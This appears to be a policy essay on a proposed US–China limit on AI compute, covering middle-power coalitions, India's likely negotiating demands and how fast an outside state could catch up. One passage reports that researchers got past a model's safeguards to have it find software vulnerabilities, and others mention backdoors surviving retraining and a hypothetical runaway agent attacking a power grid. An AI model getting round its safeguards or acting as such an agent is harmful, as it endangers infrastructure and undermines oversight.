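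The bloc's members would start well behind. According to the memo, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. In the data on large clusters that the memo cites, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Europe planned to add five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. If engineers could link 500,000 H100-class chips and keep them as busy as in a typical training run, a run on them would pass California's frontier threshold in about six days.

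That would be enough to train a serious model, though probably not to stay at the frontier for long. The European commitments behind these sites total just over €20 billion, roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028. American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project needn't match that spending. DeepSeek and France's Mistral came fairly close to the frontier with much less, and the partnership could concentrate on reliability, which hospitals, banks and governments need before they trust AI with important work.

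According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. The partnership would try to "call home" many of them with good salaries and an attractive purpose. But the 87 would include someone who left Toronto for California twenty years ago and doesn't want to return, and the most-cited researchers aren't always the people who know how to run a very large training job. Still, if a frontier laboratory relies on fewer than 150 people, as David Luan suggested, the partnership would need only a small part of the list, plus some engineers who aren't on it.

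The plan's weakest assumption, acknowledged in its notes, is continued access to American-produced processors, which are what "sufficient computing power" means in practice. Washington could therefore stop a project meant to end dependence on Washington. To escape this, the plan's members would need to invest separately in chipmaking, which would take many years.

### Whether a third project would unsettle a deal

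Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to reach the frontier, and perhaps pass it, and to stop either the United States or China from setting the rules alone. They don't discuss a limit agreed between the two countries, and the partnership's effect on such an agreement would depend on the agreement's terms. The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues would make the project illegal, since a single competitive model would take far more than the permitted 10^24 operations. Members would have to abandon the project or stay outside the agreement. The partnership would fit more easily under Plan A, because it could train models up to the same ceiling as everyone else.

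The partnership's size alone should not alarm the US or China. The 500,000 chips planned for Europe are about as many as the hidden Chinese project has in the AI Futures Project's worst case, and that project would still need more than a decade to win. But the European chips would be newer than H100s, and the partnership would keep buying more while hiring the researchers who could make do with fewer chips. Officials in Washington who were already unsure about restraint would have a third competitor to worry about, and Chinese officials might suspect the partnership of working for the Americans.

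Secrets would be hard to keep in a laboratory staffed by a dozen nations. This would help verification, because a forbidden training run would probably leak. The memo's preference for a few core sites would also make inspections simpler. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold technology, and they count this as an advantage. But it would be a problem for a regime that depends on dangerous algorithms staying scarce, because its members would need to withhold some of them.

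The partnership could strengthen a regime by training inspectors, because people who have built a frontier model know what a disguised training run looks like and which excuses are implausible. It would also give its members something to offer, such as placing their largest clusters under joint monitoring in return for a vote on the ceiling. They would have to make that offer early, because a laboratory that has nearly caught up will have investors, employees and generals who want it to continue, and Washington and Beijing would have more reason to sabotage it than to negotiate.

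### Dependence

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks much of this misreads what middle powers can do. In January 2026 he made "the case for pivoting from global governance to national interests" on his blog, *Threading the Needle*. In February, he and Dean Ball made the economic case in *The Race Worth Winning*, which argues that middle powers can compete in, and even lead, the race to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. On this view, a country that spends its diplomatic effort on a treaty the leading countries don't want is neglecting its schools, hospitals and power grid, where it could do something useful.

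Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), published in The Straits Times five days after Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, he argued that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make their problems worse. If he is right, the bloc's bargaining position is weak because its members would be threatening their own suppliers.

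This objection is close to decisive in the short run against using sanctions to secure restraint. A government whose tax office runs on American models can't sensibly start an AI embargo against the United States. Middle powers have better answers to the objection if their aims are more modest. The dependence is partly mutual, because American companies need foreign customers and parts. Washington and Beijing also compete for these countries, so a government that gets bad terms from one can at least talk to the other.

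Middle powers could reduce their dependence selectively. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends pooling only what requires scale, while each country keeps control of its own applications. It suggests starting with AI for transport, health care, telecommunications and other regulated fields, where reliability and legal control matter more than price. This would not produce a frontier model, but losing access to one would do less damage, so the threat of a cutoff would carry less weight.

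In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht advised these countries to find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build economic and foreign policy around it. He has since become more ambitious. According to Tom Reed, who introduced an interview with him, he now wants a group of allied democracies to build frontier models together for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, several times Europe's total commitment to its new computing sites. He therefore accepts blocs in principle, but seems to object to countries trying to govern a technology while owning almost none of it.

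### Different aims

The potential members also want different things. At the General Assembly in September, Emmanuel Macron said that every region should develop its own computing power and models, and that France intended to take part in the frontier race. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked technology companies for bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried that the benefits would go to too few countries. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Valtonen, compared access to computing power with a national grain reserve and said this had "nothing to do with the race for frontier AI".

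France could not join a coalition against superintelligence without giving up the race it has just entered. Finland would have to help pay to compete in that race if the middle powers chose a shared frontier project instead. Canada might be comfortable with either, since it signed both of the autumn's declarations and promised $1.6 billion to Cohere, its main AI company.

The September call is some evidence that governments can agree on procedures without agreeing on aims. Germany and Kenya have very different AI industries, but both could support a text that combined safety testing with wider access to expertise because it set no numerical limits. Proposing a limit would revive the dispute, since one that had no effect in Kenya might close a laboratory in Germany. A compute regime would need the external testing and incident reporting they did agree on, so a bloc could usefully develop these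 while its members still disagreed about superintelligence.

### Picking off the members

Even a bloc with common aims could lose its members one at a time. Suppose a country values the bloc's success at $10 billion and thinks it has an even chance. Any separate offer above $5 billion should tempt that country to leave. If its departure cuts the bloc's chances to one in five, Washington can win over the next country for a little more than $2 billion. Because later defectors can expect smaller offers, every member has a reason to leave before the others do.

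Some countries already work with both other middle powers and the United States. Norway launched the September call with Finland, and the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* announced the country's entry into an American-led group on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. India belongs to the same group. As a member, Norway can still ask for a UN agency, but its ministers have something to lose if they press too hard for one.

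In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj considers a coalition that would bargain for access to American models by combining Dutch, Korean and Japanese strength in the chip industry with Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. He concedes that the United States might break it up by dealing with the allies separately, but argues that Leicht's joint project could fail in the same way. However, a split would leave the coalition's members with very little, whereas a half-finished joint project, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, would still leave its members with trained engineers, data and computers.

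Members could make leaving more expensive by adopting the binding, reciprocal procurement that Brookings proposes. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, so a country that left would lose its orders. If those orders were worth $3 billion to each member, the price of the first defection in the example would rise from $5 billion to $8 billion, and the price of the second from $2 billion to $5 billion.

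They could also avoid arrangements that a single departure can ruin. If each of six members had a 30 per cent chance of accepting a separate offer, a bloc that needed all six would survive about 12 per cent of the time, while one that needed any four would survive about 74 per cent of the time. Defections tend to encourage others, so the second figure would be lower in practice. Some members are also hard to replace, and a coalition built on chipmaking machines would have no ready substitute for the Netherlands. Model testing is easier to share. If Canada stopped testing models for the group, Singapore or Germany could take over most of the work, so Washington would gain less by persuading Canada to leave.

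The next attempt to gather a larger group may come from outside the September signatories. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that month that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The United States, China and India all belong to the G20, whose leaders normally issue a declaration only when every member accepts it.

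## What India would want from a negotiation

India will be present if Burnham raises AI at the G20, but its government has published no position on limiting compute. Any guess at its demands has to rest on officials' statements about technology in general and on which agreements India has joined or stayed out of. Indian commentators have said much more than officials, and they disagree with one another.

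### What India has to bargain with

The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme that began in March 2024, has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion), of which 44 per cent is for computing power. The government approves private companies as suppliers and subsidises the start-ups and researchers who rent from them. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, these companies had brought in more than 45,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, such as the H100) by June 2026. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives official figures of 237 subsidised projects, sharing 9.3 million GPU-hours, and 20 proposals for Indian foundation models.

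The 45,000 chips could supply nine million hours of computing in less than nine days. If all the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity, the 237 projects together would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, roughly an eighth of California's threshold for a single frontier model. The whole pool could reach that threshold in about two months if engineers could link it up, but they can't, because it belongs to more than a dozen companies that use different chips in different buildings. Some of the pool may also go to foreign customers, since Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) predicts that the suppliers will look for business abroad.

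The chips come from Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. A junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in August that India's system "draws on globally sourced GPUs". India is working on its own GPU, but the government was still finalising the roadmap in November, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

Private data centres matter more than the public pool. In *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (Kotasthane, 2026), Pranay Kotasthane of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, puts India's total data centre capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, at most about a tenth of what China or the United States has. Google plans to spend $15 billion on a gigawatt-scale site in Visakhapatnam. In February, at a summit he was hosting, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of AI investment within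 two years (Kanchwala, 2026, *India in Talks With Social Media Platforms on Age-Based Restrictions*). Trump's November threat to stop American companies from building data centres abroad puts some of that investment in doubt.

India's engineers are a more secure asset. Kotasthane writes that nearly all of the world's 25 largest chip-design companies have a design centre in India. The companies own the designs, though. As part of a scheme to support Indian-owned chip designers, the government estimated their combined annual revenue at less than ₹150 crore (under $20 million).

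India is also Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally*. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services agreed to equip 50,000 employees with Anthropic's models.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, has proposed using such assets for protection, a strategy he calls "Mutually Assured Disruption". As IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026) describes it, India would concentrate on a few parts of the supply chain, rather than try to make everything at home, and become so important in them that cutting India off would hurt the country that did it. Chip design already provides some of this leverage, but it works much more slowly than an American export order, which can take effect the same day. If every chip designer in Bengaluru stopped work tomorrow,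 this year's processors would still ship on time, and only some of next year's would be late.

### Chips and models that nobody can withdraw overnight

Anthropic received one such order on 12 June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government told the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

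Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, but Indian writers usually describe this as a cut-off of foreign users. Its other models kept working. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same ones. It trained a new filter, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline.

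The order probably did little damage in India, because Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier and few banks or hospitals could have come to rely on them. It still made a strong impression, because it gave no details of the security concern and treated Indian banks the same as Russian ones. An opinion piece in Mint, *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, used the order to argue that India needs its own models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

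While the models were still off, Krishnan was in Washington leading India's delegation to a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to build AI supply chains without China. On 25 June he told the South China Morning Post that American officials had said "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance." *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) attributes this assurance only to the Indian side, and it appears to have been verbal. The day after Krishnan spoke, the American government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. Unnamed sources told Outlook Business that some Indian agencies and companies had recently received access to Mythos for cyber defence. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its foreign partners' access.

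India would therefore want the assurance in writing, and a useful clause would treat chips and models differently. Chips already in India would keep working after an export ban, but Indian data centres would fall behind over several years, so India would need guaranteed quantities of chips. Kotasthane makes a similar point about Pax Silica, where membership doesn't guarantee any particular volume or price. Access to a model that runs on an American company's computers can end in minutes, so the clause on models would need a notice period, a stated reason and a duty to restrict only the dangerous use. India might also ask for a copy of the weights to be kept in India, so that it could run the model if the supplier withdrew.

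Washington would resist all of this. The June order dealt with what officials believed was an urgent flaw, and no president would willingly promise to wait ninety days before acting on the next one. American companies would object most to the copy of the weights, because an Indian employee or a Chinese hacker could steal it. A shorter notice period with an exception for emergencies would be easier to agree on, but it wouldn't have helped in June, because the US government thought it was facing an emergency.

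India's other protection is having several suppliers. Suppose two suppliers each have a 10 per cent chance of cutting India off in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of India losing both in the same year is 1 per cent. A compute regime would make their decisions less independent, because the United States and China would be enforcing the same rules. If they jointly found India in violation, the chance of losing the second supplier after the first might be close to 100 per cent. India could keep using any open Chinese models it had already downloaded, though these would soon be out of date.

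### No permanent second tier

The United States has already published one plan for dividing up the world's AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. A small group of close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could buy none. India was in the large middle group, where each country could import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. A company in one of these countries could also buy about 1,700 a year without a licence.

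The limit of 50,000 chips would have been plenty for most countries in the middle group, but India would have reached it quickly. India's public pool alone has nearly that many GPUs, though some are weaker than H100s. At one gigawatt, the Visakhapatnam site could power roughly 700,000 H100s, about fourteen times India's allowance. Google could have applied for an exemption as a trusted cloud provider, but it could then have put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in India.

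The cap was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month. C. Raja Mohan, a foreign-policy scholar, writes in *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026) that India's status "capped" its imports and obstructed the training of large models. That seems too strong for a limit that never came into force, although companies deciding where to build in early 2025 had to take it seriously. Kotasthane complains instead that nobody in India can plan ten years of investment around rules that change every few months.

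India's standing has improved since. It joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, at a ceremony where the US ambassador promised to replace "coercive dependencies" with trusted partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Reminds of potato chips’*. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) that the declaration offers trusted partners the full range of American AI technology, so far without a licensing requirement. He also thinks India should wait for details before celebrating.

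That month's interim trade deal may give India better leverage. According to *Under Xi and Trump, the US-China tech race is heating up*, a column in The Indian Express, the United States lowers its tariffs on Indian goods to 18 per cent under the deal, and India commits to buying $500 billion of American energy, technology and farm products. India can't buy technology that Washington refuses to license, so its negotiators could ask that the value of any refused purchase count towards the $500 billion. American exporters would then lose sales whenever officials tightened the rules.

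India would probably insist that a compute treaty sort countries by published criteria that it could meet. The Diffusion Rule had no provision for moving from the middle group to the top one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off likewise left India no way to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state, and Indian commentators often bring up the nuclear order when they discuss AI. An acceptable clause might admit a country to the top group once its export controls and data centre security met a set standard, and review every country's status at fixed intervals.

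American officials would object that automatic promotion gives away their leverage. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment recommends telling countries that they can move up but leaving the exact requirements vague. China might resist more strongly, since formal equality with the United States would be worth a little less to Beijing if India received it too.

### Security against China and Pakistan

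India has a disputed 3,488-kilometre border with China, and it fought Pakistan in May 2025. It would judge a compute regime partly by how it affected the Chinese and Pakistani armies. Kotasthane writes that distrust of China already shapes what India buys. The government keeps Huawei out of 5G networks, and he takes for granted that India won't build its AI on Huawei's chips, whatever they cost.

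A ceiling on civilian AI that exempted military computers would be close to worthless for India, since the Chinese army's computers are the ones it fears. Its negotiators would want the same limits to cover military sites and would want to read the inspectors' reports. China would surely refuse to let India see inside a military data centre, so a more realistic clause would have third-country inspectors certify only that a site was below the limit.

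India would worry about Pakistan getting chips and models through China. It could ask suppliers to report any large transfer to South Asia. Pakistan would demand the same information about sales to India, and since India buys far more, the reports would reveal more about India than about Pakistan.

India and Pakistan have one precedent that could extend to data centres. A 1988 agreement bars each from attacking the other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the installations' locations every January since 1992, even in years of crisis. They could add data centres to the lists. But mutually assured compute destruction depends on data centres remaining targets, so India and Pakistan would be protecting facilities that the United States and China had agreed to threaten.

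A former Indian ambassador to China makes a different proposal in The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*. He wants India to adopt Biden and Xi's 2024 promise on human control of nuclear weapons, and to press every nuclear power to affirm it. He also wants India included in arrangements for reporting AI incidents. Both requests would be easy to grant, and Washington would have little reason to refuse. Nobody could verify the nuclear promise, but a direct line to New Delhi might keep India from mistaking an American company's runaway agent for a Chinese attack if the agent broke into an Indian power grid.

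### Who holds the switch

India's officials have spoken most plainly about foreign control of equipment inside the country. In a speech reported in Biometric Update's *India pushes for strategic autonomy in biometrics, DPI and AI*, Krishnan warned about kill switches, which let someone shut down a device remotely. India already makes telecoms companies buy from approved suppliers and bars government departments from buying uncertified surveillance equipment. Krishnan said India may have to extend such rules, particularly for AI. The article gives the example of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner with Russian backing that lost access to Microsoft's cloud because of sanctions, and notes that DigiLocker, the government's service for storing citizens' documents, runs on Amazon's cloud.

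Some Indian businesspeople want the same for satellites. In Business Standard's *India must hold satellite 'kill switch', avoid reliance on one firm* (2026), Sunil Bharti Mittal, founder of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, said the kill switch "should not be sitting somewhere else" and that all satellite traffic should pass through India. His company has a commercial interest in satellite rules, but the view is common. He wants India both to monitor foreign operators and to be free of their control.

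Plan A would have India accept almost the opposite, because a rival, most naturally China, would supply the codes that keep its chips running. Even an American code would revive the argument about June. Relying on foreign codes would also defeat one purpose of the models India unveiled in November. The largest, EKA-1, can run on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any outside network. Such a computer can't download a code from abroad or report to a foreign inspector, so someone would have to carry the code in by hand.

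Several countries would have a stake in many of India's planned systems. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a supercomputer that G42, a state-owned Emirati company, agreed to build in India with the American company Cerebras. Emirati money will pay for it, the chips will be American, and Indian law will require the data to stay in India. This requirement protects the data but gives India no control over spare parts or software updates.

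India could ask to exempt a limited number of chips for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. Kotasthane thinks these are the only uses for which India needs AI that foreigners can't switch off, and that they don't require training frontier models from scratch. Engineers could instead adapt existing open models and run them on computers that India controls, which takes far fewer chips.

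How dangerous that exemption would be depends on the treaty. Suppose India could keep 10,000 H100s away from inspectors. Running at the same 40 per cent of capacity, the chips would need about nine and a half months to reach California's frontier threshold. By then, the monitored laboratories under Plan A would be far ahead. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, the same chips would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in three days. The United States and China could accept the exemption under Plan A, but both would oppose it under the halt because it would ruin the treaty.

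### Room to grow

A compute cap would come when India's data centre capacity is only starting to grow. By Kotasthane's figures, Americans have at least forty times as much capacity per person as Indians do. If a treaty let every country double its capacity, India could go from 1.5 gigawatts to 3, and the United States from at least 15 to at least 30. The gap between them would also double, from at least 13.5 gigawatts to at least 27.

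The halt would affect India almost at once. Socket AI, a Bengaluru company, had government support to build EKA-1, a model for mathematics, coding and reasoning in more than a hundred languages. According to Financial Express, EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for each token. This gives about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, assuming the model uses all its parameters for every token. That is slightly over the draft's limit, so the draft would have presumed EKA-1 to be a bid for superintelligence.

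Plan A would suit India much better, because it could keep building data centres. Vaishnaw says he wants India to become the world's capital for AI applications in farming, health care and education. Most of that requires running models rather than training bigger ones. India could accept a strict limit on training in return for no limit on ordinary use, as long as inspectors could tell the two apart.

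If the treaty did limit chips, India would want a minimum allowance, so that no cap applied to a country until its capacity per person reached, say, a quarter of the American level. The United States would probably oppose a formula based on population, and so would rich countries with few people and plans for large amounts of compute, such as the United Arab Emirates. China would gain as much from the formula as India would, but it might still prefer to keep India behind.

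India might be unable to use a large allowance for years. Kotasthane calls electricity a binding constraint on its ambitions, along with delays over land and construction. India's negotiators should therefore make sure that an unused allowance doesn't expire. Money is less of a problem than it was. In July the government approved a second chip industry programme with an outlay of ₹127,500 crore, about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source* reports a target of 100,000 GPUs, which would more than double the public pool.

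### A vote

The ambassador insists in his article that rules for frontier AI be multilateral, but India's government has been selective about which groups it joins. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai with 29 countries. India stayed out. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warned that this could isolate India and reduce its influence over future rules. The ambassador thinks India is unlikely to join what he considers a Chinese project presented as multilateral.

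Distrust of China can explain that decision, but not why India also declined the Nordic-led September call. India did join Pax Silica, where the United States sets much of the agenda but the attraction is access to technology. So far it has put more effort into securing supplies than into gaining a formal say. It may be waiting for a body that matters, because a vote in WAICO or on a non-binding declaration would give it no control over anyone's chips.

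A vote in a compute regime would give India some control. Suppose the Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues added India as a third member. Under majority rule, India would cast the deciding vote whenever the United States and China disagreed, and under consensus it could block any decision. Both founders would resist giving one country so much power, and Japan, Brazil and the European Union would ask for seats of their own. India might have to accept one vote among ten or fifteen. It would then care more about a clause exempting countries from amendments they had voted against. The founders would probably object that this clause amounted to a veto.

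### Whether a deal would help India at all

Raja Mohan, in *AI is now a great-power game. That poses a test for India*, writes that India should welcome any agreement between the United States and China that makes AI less dangerous, but he raises three difficulties. First, India has to manage its position between the two powers, as a member of both Pax Silica and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies in which China has the most weight. Second, it has to compete with China for influence in developing countries, to which China can offer chips and data centres as well as models. Third, talks about stability could turn into an effort to make rules for everyone else, which he calls a "condominium", meaning joint rule by the two powers.

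Raja Mohan expects rivalry to limit that danger, since two countries competing for customers have trouble acting as a cartel. A defence and technology adviser writing in The Indian Express is much more worried. He argues that the rivalry has been India's greatest geopolitical asset, because it led Washington to share technology and companies to open factories in India as an alternative to China. He thinks any accommodation between the two powers makes India less useful to both, even if it is good for safety. He concludes that India needs its own capability first, because diplomatic skill can't make up for a lack of technology.

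Events so far partly support each of them. In November the US and Chinese governments were discussing guardrails while Washington tightened its chip controls, so the rivalry has survived the talks, as Raja Mohan expected. But a compute treaty would require far more cooperation than the 2026 talks did, and India would lose more leverage under one than it has lost so far.

Kotasthane calls India a "consumer-integrator", a country that buys chips and models from others and builds services with them. Such a country wants many competing suppliers, so he would have India refuse to join any coalition that restricts open models, including Chinese ones. Indian companies can run these models on whatever chips they have. He also objects to treating AI like nuclear weapons and prefers to see it as a general-purpose technology. If he is right, India would see a compute regime as a cartel of its two main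 suppliers.

He made that case in April, and the events of June strengthened his warning about relying on the United States. His advice on open models is more disputed. The former ambassador would keep Chinese models out of government systems and critical infrastructure, and would require any used elsewhere to be security-tested and hosted locally. Kotasthane largely agrees about defence and intelligence, because a backdoor might survive retraining. They differ mainly over how worried India should be when an ordinary company uses a Chinese model because it is cheap.

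These writers' conclusions depend on how likely superintelligence is to be a disaster for India, but none of them estimates that chance. If it is tiny, India should mostly care about its share of the market. If Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence could kill everyone, preventing that would be worth losing some bargaining power between Washington and Beijing. Government statements don't settle the matter. Krishnan has spoken of a "judicious mix" of foreign and domestic technology, which fits almost any view of the risk.

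### Demands that conflict

India can't easily have both equal status and secret data centres. If it won an exemption from inspection for its armed forces, China would claim one too, and India would want Chinese military sites inspected. India could ask for exemptions in proportion to each country's needs, but China has the larger army and could claim a larger exemption. India might be safer if both countries let inspectors into all their data centres, but its officials' statements about foreign control suggest they would find that very hard to accept.

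Equal treatment would also be awkward in South Asia, because a treaty without tiers would give Pakistan the same right to buy chips as India. A tiered treaty might place India above Pakistan, and India would then object less to having tiers.

India would want both secure access to American technology and strategic autonomy, and the two conflict. The more chips Washington guarantees, the more it will want to know where they are and who uses them, and the more it will press India to remove Chinese equipment. Bhandari expects India to hedge against any crippling dependence on the United States and, if it excludes Chinese suppliers at all, to do so for its own reasons. American negotiators may respond to that hedging by offering India a smaller guarantee.

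A regime that limited training but allowed companies to publish open model weights might satisfy India for a while. But if the United States and China later stopped publication on safety grounds, India would lose its main alternative to renting from American companies.

India would have to decide which of these demands to give up. Judging by what it has signed so far, it would probably settle for a modest vote and accept inspectors in civilian data centres if the treaty guaranteed its supply of chips and exempted its military computers. Washington might agree to those terms, but Beijing would also have to accept a secure supply of chips for a rival on its border, and military computers there that Chinese inspectors could not examine.

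## Could a state outside the agreement break it?

India or another large state that rejected the terms could break a compute agreement by training a more capable model than the United States and China allowed themselves. That would take chips, engineers and time, and researchers have measured some of these requirements. A state could also do serious damage without such a model, by attacking data centres or sheltering companies that wanted to cheat.

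### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate where AI chips went. It finds that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. That would leave 18 per cent in other countries. Advocates of a two-party deal often assume that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, which would leave about 10 per cent. Their figure goes back to an older Epoch AI count of large clusters, from May 2025, which gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 per cent.

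The difference between the two estimates doesn't show that the two powers' share is falling, because one counts clusters and the other counts chips delivered over several years. The American share of new compute was 60–63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

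China's share of AI compute depends heavily on the unit used. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11 per cent by electricity use but only around 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power against that of one H100 chip, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Smuggling also makes the share harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025.

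Stanford University's AI institute estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (Stanford HAI, 2026). Eighteen per cent of that is about three million, or six times what the hidden Chinese project has in AI 2040's worst case. But this compute is scattered across dozens of countries, and American companies own some of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government could order them to apply the agreement in their foreign data centres.

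Some very large sites may soon open elsewhere. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters included these plans:

| Planned site | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, Jamnagar, India | 1 | 1.1 million | 2027 |
| Fluidstack, France | 1 | 1.3 million | 2028 |
| South-west South Korea | 3 | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| US–UAE campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 | 20 million | 2030 |
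| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 | 5.1 million | 2031 |

Epoch AI calls its Korean, Emirati and Saudi figures very rough, and developers may never finish some of these sites. Still, Epoch listed the planned second phase of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, now the world's largest AI data centre, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the Reliance site would be nearly as big. At 40 per cent of capacity, it could take under three days to pass California's frontier threshold and about forty minutes to pass the limit of 10^24 operations in the halt drafted by Scher and colleagues. The site would use Nvidia chips, so an agreement signed before Nvidia delivered them could leave Reliance with an empty building.

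### How far behind the others are

An outside state could start from a downloaded open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index of capability. That gap is about as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Running a downloaded model also takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on a cluster of just a few.

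The lag may be longer than four months in the areas that worry governments most. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentator's survey, mentions a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The lag would also grow under a deal. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and if Beijing stopped them publishing, outside states would have only the models they had already saved.

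China is the best evidence of what a country can do with far fewer chips. Its models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Heffernan also summarises a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute. The study estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is around six and a half. It attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Beijing has rejected American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report on the same study.

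A simple calculation also gives a lag of about 13 months for a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the leaders' effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year. A developer with a sixteenth of their compute, growing at the same rate, is then ln 16 / ln 12.3 ≈ 1.1 years behind. One with a hundredth is about 22 months behind.

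### The catch-up calculation

A developer in that position never catches up, because the leaders keep moving. An agreement would change this by making the leaders stop.

Suppose the United States and China agree on a fixed ceiling on AI capability, and an outside state has one hundredth of the compute it would need to reach that ceiling with today's methods. Each year, better algorithms divide the compute needed by *a*, and the state multiplies its own compute by *c*. It reaches the ceiling after T years, where (a × c)^T = 100, so T = ln 100 / ln (a × c).

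If the state gets no new chips, it would take about 4.2 years to get there with algorithms improving threefold a year, or about 2.6 years with algorithms improving sixfold. It would also take about 2.6 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and the state doubles its compute every year, because the two gains multiply to sixfold.

Nobody knows the right value of *a*. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The highest comes from a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher about "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level falls. An outside state would be trying to match such a level, so the high figure can't simply be dismissed, although Scher offers it tentatively. With a sixtyfold improvement each year, the state would match that level in a little over a year.

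| Case | Algorithms improve each year by | The state's compute | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3× | Stays the same | 4.2 |
| Faster algorithms | 6× | Stays the same | 2.6 |
| State keeps buying chips | 3× | Doubles yearly | 2.6 |
| Highest published estimate | 60× | Stays the same | 1.1 |
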